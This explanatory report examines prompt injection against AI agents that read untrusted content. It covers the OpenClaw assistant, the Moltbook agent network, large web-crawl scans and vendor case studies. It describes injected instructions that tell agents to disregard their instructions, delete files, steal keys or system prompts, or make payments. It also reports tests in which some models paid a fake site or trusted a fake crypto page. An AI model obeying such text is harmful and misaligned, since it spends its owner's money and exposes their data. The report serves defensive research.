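# Prompt injection in AI agents that read untrusted web content, and how often it appears in posts written by agents

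## What prompt injection is and how agents come to read untrusted text

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI language model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes in text and writes a continuation. If the program only chats, a successful injection usually produces only a wrong or silly answer. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output can trigger actions such as fetching a page, sending a message or running a command. An injection written by a stranger can therefore cause an agent to take such actions on its owner's computer.

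Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, much of it on ordinary web pages. Since January 2026, some of it has also come from Moltbook, a social network where the accounts belong to AI agents, which read each other's posts.

### Context, tools and credentials

A model's context is all the input it processes when it generates text. It is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the end, and repeats the process with the longer string. The output depends only on the context and what the model learned in training.

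Several parties write the model's input. The product's developer usually puts standing instructions at the top, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the system prompt. NIST gives the example of instructions to act as a concise financial assistant. The user's request and the rest of the conversation so far come next.

A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request for it in the right format. The model only writes text. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a museum opens on Mondays. The model writes a request for the museum's page, and the software fetches the page and pastes its text into the context. The model may then write an answer or request another page.

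Many tools need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account or system. An agent that sends email holds a credential for the mailbox. The mail server checks that credential but not why the email was sent, so an email that a stranger persuaded the agent to send passes the same check as one the owner wanted.

### Why fetched text can work as an order

In the museum example, the model generates its answer from a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's question and the museum's page. If the page includes a sentence addressed to AI readers, that sentence is in the sequence too, in the same language and the same kind of tokens as the user's question. The weakness is that the model has to work out from the text which sentences are instructions to follow, and although it may well get this right, nothing guarantees that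 it will.

Older software had a similar problem. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless programmers used to build those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could then run their own commands on the database. The solution was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the text.

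In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two misleads people who know web security well. In his example, a recruiter's system has a model score CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV to get it approved for interview. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such built-in distinction and only predicts the next token. David C thinks a complete fix may never come and prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that somebody without privileges can trick into acting for them. The resulting advice is to use ordinary software outside the model to set firm limits on what the system can do.

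Current systems label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured models' internal states and found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style, even when the label contradicts it. Training can also help. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank a developer's rules above a user's request, and both above third-party text. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes this ranking as a preference rather than a partition. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

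All of these measures change how often a model obeys injected text, but none rules it out, so the results of research on agents are largely percentages. By contrast, a parameterised query, used properly, prevents SQL injection entirely.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". It became widely known that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's model GPT-3 was told to translate a passage but followed instructions in the passage instead. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that companies were already building products by adding whatever a user typed to a prewritten instruction. Within days, a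 recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users made it post things unrelated to jobs for fun.

Willison at first hoped that prompts could work like parameterised queries, with separate slots for instructions and data. Four days after naming the attack, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had no reliable remedy. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post on the attack, saying that separate slots were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the models of the time.

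In all these early cases the attacker typed to the model, which is called direct prompt injection. The developer often has the most to lose, because their product misbehaves in public. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user writes the injected text. The attacker places text where an application is likely to retrieve it, and never needs access to the application. The victim is a user who may have asked only for a summary.

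Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat feature (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and described how the attack could lead to known security threats, including data theft, fraud, denial of service and worms. A worm is possible because an assistant that both reads and sends email can pass an injection on to the next assistant. The demonstrations showed that the attack works on real products, but not how often anyone attempts it. Few agents existed to attack in early 2023.

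NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. Direct injection requires the ability to send queries to the model, while indirect injection requires control over a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will take in while it works.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting round the restrictions on what a model may produce, for instance by persuading a chatbot to write something its maker forbids. Willison (2024) objected to the loose use of the terms in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a mixture of trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. If a web page gets a shopping agent to recommend a particular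 kettle, that is prompt injection but not jailbreaking, because recommending a kettle breaks no safety rule. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to prevent it.

OWASP and MITRE, whose lists of security risks many companies work from, use the term more broadly and classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. A statistic on "prompt injection" may therefore include cases of people jailbreaking their own chatbots, which have no bearing on what agents encounter on the web.

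### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant by Peter Steinberger that people install on a computer and talk to through a messaging app. At the end of January 2026, when it was about two months old, it had over 114,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). A screenshot on Willison's site shows that its tools can run commands, search the web, fetch a page and operate a browser. Owners commonly connect it to their email and other private data. They extend it with "skills", which are bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that other people have written and shared.

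Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. As on Reddit, accounts publish posts in topic-based communities, called submolts, and comment and vote on one another's posts. For *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from the site's first eleven weeks, spread over 6,730 communities. They counted 175,886 agents that had posted. Their record of comments is incomplete.

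An agent joins Moltbook through a skill. Its owner sends it a link to Moltbook's skill file, the agent follows the instructions there to register, and the owner confirms ownership by posting on Twitter. The agent receives a key, a credential that lets whoever holds it post under the agent's name. An early copy of the file, on the *Moltbook* page of the skill-sharing site ClawHub, includes commands for fetching the feed, posting, commenting, voting and creating communities, and a warning never to send the key to any other site.

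The file also instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its periodic checklist, so strangers' posts reach the agent without anyone asking for them. OpenClaw wakes the agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. The default in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation is every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and the owner can change the interval or switch the heartbeat off. Each time it wakes, the agent goes through its checklist, where the Moltbook entry has its own interval. In the early copy of the skill, that interval was four hours or more, or about six checks a day. In a later copy, on ClawHub's *Molt Skills* page, it is 30 minutes, or 48 checks a day. The security company Zenity also gives 30 minutes as the default and notes that no human reviews what comes in.

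By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, which includes its conversation history with the owner, so strangers' posts can end up in the same context as private messages. OpenClaw offers a separate session as an option. Besides fetching posts, the checklist entry has the agent download another file of instructions from Moltbook's own site and follow it. This is not prompt injection in the strict sense, because the owner agreed to it by installing the skill, but it gives whoever controls the site an ongoing way to instruct every agent that uses the skill. Willison worried about this at launch, and ClawHub's security scan flagged the skill as suspicious for the same reason.

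People can post through agent accounts too. The skill file includes the line "Your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook". One person can also run many accounts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that a database left open to outsiders held about 1.5 million agent accounts belonging to some 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. An "agent-authored post" is therefore any post published through an agent's account, even if a human dictated the text.

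It is unclear how much of the site humans write. Gautam and colleagues describe the posts as the work of autonomous agents only, but Li (2026) disagrees in *The Moltbook Illusion*, based on when accounts post. An agent that posts on a schedule leaves regular gaps between posts, and a person who tells it to post immediately makes the gaps irregular. For each of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. Li reads a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous posting and a ratio above 1.0 as human prompting. The ratio was below 0.5 for 26.5% of the accounts and above 1.0 for 36.8%. The remaining 36.7% could be either.

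Those figures are rough. An agent that decides afresh at each check whether to post, and usually doesn't, would have a ratio just under 1 and fall in the ambiguous group, so the autonomous share may well be higher than 26.5%. Irregular posting can also come from an unreliable computer. Li found other signs of human involvement more often among the irregular accounts (28.5% of the most irregular had owners with no Twitter followers, against 18.3% of the most regular), but the association is weak. It seems safe to conclude that many posts have a human behind them, though the number is unclear.

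Whether a human or a bot wrote a post makes little difference to an agent that reads it. More importantly, Tran points out that one bot's output on such a network becomes another bot's input, so an agent that obeys an injected instruction to post something can pass the instruction on.

### From a published post to an action

Suppose, as a harmless example, that Ines has an OpenClaw agent that manages her calendar and takes part in a gardening community on Moltbook. Someone publishes a post there about slugs. Most of it is sound advice, but one sentence is meant to get AI readers to leave a comment containing the word "turnip".

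At half past two OpenClaw wakes Ines's agent. The Moltbook entry on the checklist is due, so the model requests the latest posts. The software puts them, including the slug post, into the context along with the developer's instructions, the checklist and yesterday's conversation about a dentist's appointment. The model may then tell Ines about a useful post on slugs, warn her about the odd sentence, or write a request to publish a comment containing "turnip". If it writes the request, the comment goes up without Ines, who is at work, knowing about it, because the request is well formed and the software has a valid key.

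The slug post is an injection attempt, meaning text that someone judges to be written to redirect an AI reader, whether or not any reader obeys it. Prevalence is the share of items in a stated collection that contain such an attempt. The easiest way to measure it is pattern matching, which flags text that contains listed words or phrases without judging its purpose. This method produces false positives, such as an article about prompt injection that quotes an example, and it would have missed the slug post if its author had used wording that wasn't on the list. Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35% of Moltbook posts this way, but that figure doesn't measure how the posts' readers behaved.

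Each time Ines's agent reads the post counts as one exposure, so there is a second if the post stays near the top of the feed and the agent fetches it again half an hour later. Exposures are much harder to count than attempts. The archive of Gautam and colleagues has each post's score and number of comments but not how many agents read it. Zenity tried to estimate that number from outside by posting harmless tracked links on Moltbook and counting the visits, but this misses agents that read a post without following its link.

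If the agent publishes the comment, it has complied. The compliance rate is the share of exposures, or of trials in a test, in which the model does what the injected text asks. Many laboratory tests instead report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Each benchmark defines its own goal. An agent can comply even though the attack fails, for example if it tries to comment after using up the 50 comments a day that Moltbook's skill file allows. Prevalence and compliance also require different methods. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) first searched web pages for injected instructions, then ran controlled trials to see whether models obeyed them.

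Harm is the damage the action does to somebody, and a stray turnip does none. If the sentence had been written to make the agent send Ines's calendar to a stranger, she would have lost some privacy when the agent complied. With a payment account connected, the loss could be larger. The maximum harm depends on what the agent's tools and credentials allow.

These quantities do not necessarily rise and fall together. Suppose two communities have 1,000 posts each. The gardening community contains four attempts, a prevalence of 0.4%. One of them reaches the top of the feed, where 500 agents each read it once, and nobody reads the other three. The clock community contains 40 attempts, a prevalence of 4%, and one agent reads each. If agents in both communities comply in 2% of exposures, each time by leaving an unwanted but harmless comment, the gardening community gets about ten such comments and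 the clock community gets, on average, fewer than one. The gardening community has a tenth of the prevalence but more than twelve times as many expected cases of compliance.

An agent may also read the same post more than once. If each reading carried an independent 2% chance of compliance, an agent that checked six times a day and met the post every time would have an 11% chance of obeying it at least once that day. With 48 checks, the chance would be 62%. Real readings are unlikely to be independent, because the same model with nearly the same context tends to respond in nearly the same way. An average of 2% could mean that every agent obeys occasionally, or that a few agents on weak models obey almost every time while the rest ignore the post however often they read it.

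## Scans of ordinary web pages for injected instructions

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count of injection attempts on ordinary websites. They searched 1.2 billion pages and found attempts on 9,676, about 8 pages in every million. Most of the injected text seems to come from site owners who don't want AI companies copying their pages, and very little of it would make an agent's owner lose money or data if the agent obeyed. Google has searched the same archive and describes a similar mix, but hasn't published counts. Security companies have found individual pages with more harmful instructions, including a few meant to make agents pay for things.

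### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Common Crawl is a public archive that releases a snapshot of the web each month. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts. A host is one named server, such as a blog's or a shop's, and may hold a single page or many thousands.

To find candidates, they collected wordings from earlier research, industry reports and blog posts, many of them variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions. Swapping verbs and nouns for synonyms brought the list to 3,963 phrases. They searched for these with Aho–Corasick, an algorithm that can check a page for all the phrases in one pass, because running a trained classifier over every page would have taken too much computing power.

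The search produced 27,860 matches in the crawl. To remove false positives, two reviewers grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position on the page, opened representative pages in a browser, and checked the remaining matches individually. They judged whether the text works as an instruction to a model or just quotes or explains one. They confirmed 12,075 attempts, so 57% of the matches were false positives. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 285 had a real attempt.

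Those 12,075 attempts appear on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, a rate of about 8 per million, or one page in about 124,000. Counted by host, the rate is about 11 per million.

The paper's headline total of 15,387 attempts, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, is larger because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet. They mainly work by trying numerical addresses instead of following links, so they find servers that Common Crawl never visits. Khodayari and colleagues searched both for pages containing the injection phrases and confirmed 3,312 of the 3,346 matches. That 99% doesn't measure how common injections are, because the search returned only servers that had the phrases.

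Adding the Censys and Shodan cases changes the number of pages only modestly but multiplies the number of hosts by seven. One instruction, to repeat a fixed string forever, appears in the same wording on 1,018 hosts, almost always on only one page per host. Most of these hosts must be outside the crawl, which had only 285 affected hosts. The shared wording suggests that one operator or one piece of software is responsible, rather than many people acting independently.

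The reviewers also automatically accepted every match in the HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. This rule is sensible because sentences about disregarding instructions do not belong in headers. But it accounts for 7,887 of the 15,387 attempts, so only about half of the attempts went through the reviewers' sorting.

The cases from the crawl are also heavily clustered, with an average of 42 attempts per affected host. Six of the ten most common wordings each appear on five hosts or fewer, and together they account for roughly 4,400 pages, nearly all from the crawl. If those hosts (eleven at most) had removed the text before the crawl, the rate would have been between 4 and 5 per million instead of 8. The measured rate is good enough to show that injection attempts are rare on the pages Common Crawl collects, but not to detect small changes.

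An agent that opened 100 pages a day, picked at random from the crawl, would encounter an injection attempt about once every three and a half years. Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35% of posts on Moltbook, hundreds of times the crawl's rate, though they used only pattern matching. Real agents don't browse at random, and rates vary by site. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest among sites ranked between 100,000th and a millionth. Job listings, web hosting and shopping had raised rates even among some of the better-known sites, while banking and air travel had low ones. An agent that applies for jobs therefore probably encounters more injected instructions than one that books flights.

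### What the text is for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the attempts by meaning and labelled each group by hand. The table covers all three sources. An attempt can have more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Attempts | Share of 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the reader or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
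| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promoting a page, product or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive attempts are requests for useless output. The most common wording in the whole collection, found in 3,504 attempts on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers. Others are requests to repeat a word millions of times or to write a story about some animal. A much smaller group, 157 attempts on 24 hosts, contains commands to delete databases or files.

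Promotion covers attempts to have a page treated as the authoritative source on its subject, to get a product a glowing review, or to add links to a site. In 48 cases the text recommends a job candidate to software that screens applications.

Most bot-detection injections give an instruction meant to expose any AI that follows it. A job advert, for example, asks any AI writing an application to start with a particular phrase, so the employer can tell which applicants used one. Another 598 attempts, on only 18 hosts, are honeypots, which ask the reader to do something revealing, such as visiting a web address that no human would have reason to open.

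Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system prompt and four target secrets such as keys. One requests a copy of the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese, so even in this group it is hard to tell which attempts are serious.

Destructive commands appear in 157 of the attempts, and another 13 try to steal data. These are the relevant attempts for an owner who mainly fears losing files or secrets. They appear on at most 151 pages across all three sources. Even if all of those pages came from the crawl, they would make up about one in eight million of its pages. No category covers payments, so an attempt to make an agent buy something would have fallen under another category.

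The paper classes disruption as an "offensive" aim and protection as a "defensive" one, but most sites with one also have the other. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 are in one group and 1,795 in the other, so at least 1,617 must be in both. One published example contains a request for random numbers, followed by a declaration that any company training a model on the site surrenders its own intellectual property to the public. This is a protest against scraping, the bulk copying of websites, and it matters little whether it is labelled offensive or defensive.

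Site owners have few other ways to object. The usual one is robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary and AI agents don't always respect it. Adding a sentence to a page is easy and might at least spoil the copy an agent takes. The evidence on authorship fits this explanation. About 80% of the attempts are in material from the site's own operator, and most of the rest are in material supplied by others, such as job adverts. Visitor contributions such as comments account for 1.4%. Attempts planted by outsiders on respectable sites, the usual example in warnings about indirect prompt injection, are therefore a small share of what the search found.

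An injected instruction can affect any agent that reads the page, whatever the site owner's motive. A personal assistant asked to summarize a page fetches the same text as a scraper. If it obeys an instruction meant for scrapers to return random numbers, it will return them to a user who has never scraped anything.

### Text that visitors never see

About 70% of the attempts are in places browsers don't display. Headers are the largest group, followed by structured data (1,996 attempts), which describes a page to search engines, then programmers' comments and page metadata. The other 4,608 attempts are in ordinary page elements, where a visitor might see them.

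Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in an automated browser in January 2026 to find out whether a visitor would see the injected instructions. They classed 2,703 of the attempts as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. The hidden attempts and those in parts of a page that browsers don't display together make up nearly 88% of the total.

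Their test for hidden text also catches plenty of readable grey text, because it includes anything whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. It also includes text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor may be able to reach by scrolling. The true share of visible text is therefore probably higher than these figures, although the 70% in undisplayed places doesn't depend on the test.

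The number of hosts is also misleading here, because around 80% of the affected hosts have an attempt in a header, but most of those hosts came from Censys. Headers are still common in the crawl. Censys and Shodan accounted for only 3,312 attempts, so at least 4,575 of the 7,887 attempts in headers came from the crawl, or at least 38% of all the crawl's attempts.

Text in a header may never reach an agent, because many tools for fetching pages pass the model only the readable text, or the page's code without the headers. A count of pages with injection attempts therefore overstates how many would expose a typical agent to one. In their later trials on models, Khodayari and colleagues had to supply the server's complete response to include the headers.

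Injected text that stays up longer can reach more agents. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the crawl's affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had an injection attempt, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures can overstate how long the text lasts, because the method starts with pages that still had it in October 2025 and misses pages where it had already been removed. The check of live pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, found that 34% of the attempts in ordinary page elements had gone, for reasons such as a job listing closing. Text in headers may well last longer, since server settings change less often than job listings.

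### Google's repeated scans

Google's security researchers also scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*.

They also had trouble with false positives. Most of their initial matches were research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. To narrow the matches down, they first searched for common phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues did. They then used Google's model Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the results.

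They describe much the same aims: pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. One site trying to keep agents away lures them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also has a category for helpful guidance, in which an author asks for AI summaries to include context that helps the reader. This text is still written to redirect an AI reader, and it is harmless only because of what it requests.

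The malicious examples were mostly crude. One attempt at data theft was a site author's experiment. Several sites had commands to delete files on a user's computer, but Google thought the commands were unlikely to work. Its researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that others had published in 2025, and concluded that most of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

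Google's most quoted figure is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because Google's post doesn't give the number of cases. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. Khodayari and colleagues found one host with 2,180 attempts, and a single site like that could produce a 32% rise if the starting number was small. An increase would not be surprising, since there are more agents to attack than there were a year ago, but this figure is weak evidence of one. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate their work.

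Google and Khodayari and colleagues agree about the mix of aims, which is some reassurance that both sorted their cases sensibly. Both searched the same archive for the same kind of phrase, so their results don't independently confirm how much injected text exists.

### Sightings by security companies

Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler have each published accounts of web pages they found containing injected instructions. All three sell products that they say protect against such pages. None of them gives the number of pages it searched, so their findings show what kinds of injected instructions exist but not how common they are.

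*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, gives most space to a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contains 24 separate pieces of injected text meant to make an AI ad-review system approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which text like this had fooled a working ad-review system. The post also lists twelve other cases, including pages that try to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a paid subscription, make a donation, or send $5,000 to a stranger. Unit 42's severity ratings, which run from low to critical, depend on what the injected text's author seems to want and not on whether the text works, so a single line telling an AI reader to delete its database is rated critical.

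Unit 42 also reports that 28.6% of cases aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. It does not give the total number of cases, so these shares are hard to use. They almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so they may rest on very few cases, although other percentages in the same post require a larger total.

Plain visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, but Khodayari and colleagues classed under 2% of the injection attempts they collected as visible. Part of the gap must come from the thousands of header cases in their collection, and part probably comes from their broad test for hidden text. The two groups also drew on different pages. Together, the results suggest that a good deal of injected text is hidden, but the share depends on where researchers look.

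Unit 42 opens its post by asking AI agents to treat the contents as educational and not to follow some of the links. Strictly speaking, this is also an injection attempt, so anyone scanning the web would have to decide whether to count it.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. Some have plainly bad aims, such as sending money or stealing a key. Others are harder to take seriously, such as one that asks for a poem about corn and another that asks for repeated mentions of cows. Sewani often chooses the most alarming reading. The page listed as an attempt to steal a key also asks AI readers not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking competitions call the answer to a puzzle, so its author may have wanted to stop contestants from cheating. The page described as the most technically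 sophisticated is labelled "AI funnies" in its code. Sewani suggests that the label was meant to reassure anyone inspecting the code, but the page could equally be a joke.

Sewani also takes similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but the larger count by Khodayari and colleagues suggests that people are copying jokes and protests from one another. In that count, 54 wordings account for 95% of all attempts, and the most common one asks for random numbers, which would be an odd request to include in a criminal toolkit.

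Press coverage has also tended towards the alarming interpretation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both the Google and Forcepoint reports, opens with the claim that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. Such traps are still rare, at 8 pages per million.

The strongest evidence of deliberate fraud is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, which describes two operations. The first is a fake documentation site for a Python library (a package of ready-made code), where hidden text presents a $3 payment as a routine step towards getting an access key. Its creators filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would be likely to find it. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories under one account, each pointing to a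 similar site. The second operation is a copy of the cryptocurrency service DeBank, with hidden text that falsely identifies it to AI readers as the official site.

Zscaler tested both on 26 models. For the fake library, it built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money, and four of the models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the fake DeBank site, it asked the models which addresses they could trust. None was fooled when Zscaler included the official site. Without it, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web sources too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. The tests show that the pages can work on some models in a permissive setting, but not that anyone has lost money this way. The cryptocurrency address on the library site had received payments, but they were larger than the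 site asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also shows its payment options to human visitors, so a payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

Unlike most of what the crawl found, the first operation Zscaler described involved efforts to bring agents to the page. Ten fraudulent sites would be a tiny fraction of 1.2 billion pages, but a page that ranks well in search results could reach many agents.

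The companies' sightings can't be added together either, because some of them overlap. The $5,000 request is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and the running-shoe site that Unit 42 reported in March is one of the ten that Zscaler tied to a single account in July.

### What a crawl cannot see

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away. This excludes most social media, which Google set aside for a separate study. It may also exclude some sites with injected text, because an owner annoyed enough to insult AI scrapers in a header may well have asked crawlers to stay away.

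Both large scans also checked only text, so they would have missed instructions inside images. Some agents work from screenshots and would see those instructions. The phrase lists will also have missed attempts with disguised spelling and probably most attempts in languages other than English.

The search can also miss text that never tells the model to drop its task. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the attempts they found try to override the model's instructions directly, but this is to be expected because they searched largely for phrases that do so. The hidden text on Zscaler's fake library site presents a payment as part of the job the agent is already doing, and text like that could easily contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The method is therefore best at finding blunt demands, which a competent fraudster has good reason to avoid.

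If a site's server recognises AI agents, it can also send the injected text to them alone, and Common Crawl's program will save a copy without that text. Khodayari and colleagues mention this possibility but could not measure it.

For these reasons they call their count a lower bound. The count would have to be far too low for injection attempts to be common on the pages that Common Crawl holds. For one page in a thousand to contain an attempt, the search would have to have missed more than 99% of them. The scans can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how common attempts are on pages behind a login or in text that a server sends only to agents.

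## Counts of injection attempts in posts written by agents

Six studies of Moltbook have counted injected instructions or a broader category of content, and they report rates from 0.35% to 18.85%. The two counts limited most closely to injection attempts found them in 2.6% of posts from the site's first three days and 0.35% from its first eleven weeks. Most of the higher rates also include insults, scams, role-play or plain advice. None of the studies reports its detector's error rate, so even the narrower figures are rough. The most common attempts that researchers describe were meant only to gain upvotes and followers, but some posts were meant to make agents run commands or hand over keys.

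### The first nine days

Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers in Oslo, published the first count on 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (a moltbot, in their usage, is an agent with a Moltbook account) covers 19,802 posts from 8,827 accounts, collected through Moltbook's API. The collection included about 45% of the posts on the site at the time, but only 2,812 of some 233,000 comments. They reported that 506 posts, or 2.6%, contained embedded instructions meant to manipulate AI readers.

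They did not explain how they identified the 506. They most likely used pattern matching, because their methods appendix describes a spam score that includes a yes-or-no test for platform commands, meaning commands in the form an agent sends to Moltbook to vote, follow or post. They mention no check for false positives. The 506 also include many repeats. One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of them, nearly all copies of a single post that asked AI readers to upvote it and follow another account.

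Riegler and Gautam found platform commands in 28 of the comments, about 1% of their small sample. An account named after Adolf Hitler wrote 17 of them. It also wrote 18 of the 21 comments that they classed as manipulation, some of which tried to persuade agents to be less cautious. Riegler and Gautam conclude in the abstract that such techniques are "both effective and scalable". The counts support "scalable", since one account could post the same request dozens of times, but the study can't show that the techniques are effective because it didn't measure whether any agent obeyed.

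Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used nine days of data from the same collector, from 28 January to 5 February. They had far more comments, 345,580, along with 137,485 posts. They wrote patterns for seven types of attack and counted 15,915 instances. They describe this as about 4% of all content, but it is 3.3% of the posts and comments combined.

Only 3.7% of those instances, or about 590, were labeled "prompt injection". Embedded platform commands, labeled "API injection", made up 61.5%, or about 9,800. Another 31.9% were social engineering (attempts to persuade or deceive the reader). The other four types (hidden instructions, manipulation, data theft and hostility to humans) made up the remaining 3%.

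The 3.7% is a share of attacks. The "prompt injection" label covers about 0.12% of all posts and comments, or one in 820. That probably undercounts injection attempts, because someone who plants a platform command for AI readers is also trying to redirect them. Adding the platform commands raises the share to about 2.1%, which is probably too high, because an innocent post explaining how to use Moltbook's interface would contain the same commands.

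Zhang and colleagues' examples also show that the labels fit loosely. Their example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with working code for exploiting it. The post is both a bug report and an attack tutorial, and it isn't obviously an order to the reader. Their example of "hidden instructions" is a post with concealed text asking AI readers to reply with a set word, apparently to find out which agents would do it. This post is harmless, but it is a much clearer injection attempt than the first.

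The paper's appendix describes another scan of the same data, this time for leaked secrets and similar material. One category, "agent manipulation", includes wording meant to override an agent's instructions. It had 5,105 matches from 1,605 accounts, nearly nine times the 590 in the main count. The two scans must have used different patterns, and the gap suggests that such counts depend heavily on the list of patterns used.

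Just over half of the comments in the sample are exact copies of others, and one appears 10,637 times. A single repeated comment that happened to match a pattern could therefore also add thousands of instances to the count.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts have six times the average score of other posts, 309 against 51. A handful of posts seem to account for most of the difference, so it may not mean that more agents read attack posts. The four top-scoring posts, all of which they class as social engineering, have nearly 2.8 million points in total, which would be more than half of all attack posts' points even if each of the 15,915 instances were a separate post. Votes were also easy to fake, as the post about the voting flaw demonstrated. No post in Gautam and colleagues' later archive scores above 8,014, so Moltbook had presumably removed most of the inflated votes by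 then.

### Eleven weeks of posts

Gautam and colleagues, two of whom wrote the January report, made the largest count of injection attempts. They searched the title and text of 2,615,098 posts, published between 27 January and 14 April, for 11 patterns. Some patterns match platform commands or text that addresses AI readers directly. Others match hidden tags, imitations of the labels that mark system text, or wording that tells a model to disregard its instructions. The researchers counted every post that matched at least one pattern.

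The search flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35% of the total, from 1,746 accounts, about 1% of the accounts that had posted. These accounts averaged five flagged posts each. If most of the 506 posts from January are among the flagged posts, about 5% of all flagged posts came from the first three days, compared with less than 1% of all posts.

Gautam and colleagues describe the labels as approximate. They published the patterns so that others could improve them, but they did not measure how many flagged posts were real attempts or how many real attempts the patterns missed. In another study that used pattern matching, Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of their matches on web pages were false positives. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub for 3,721 phrases and found that 116 of 123 candidates were false positives,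 often coincidental wording or people discussing security.

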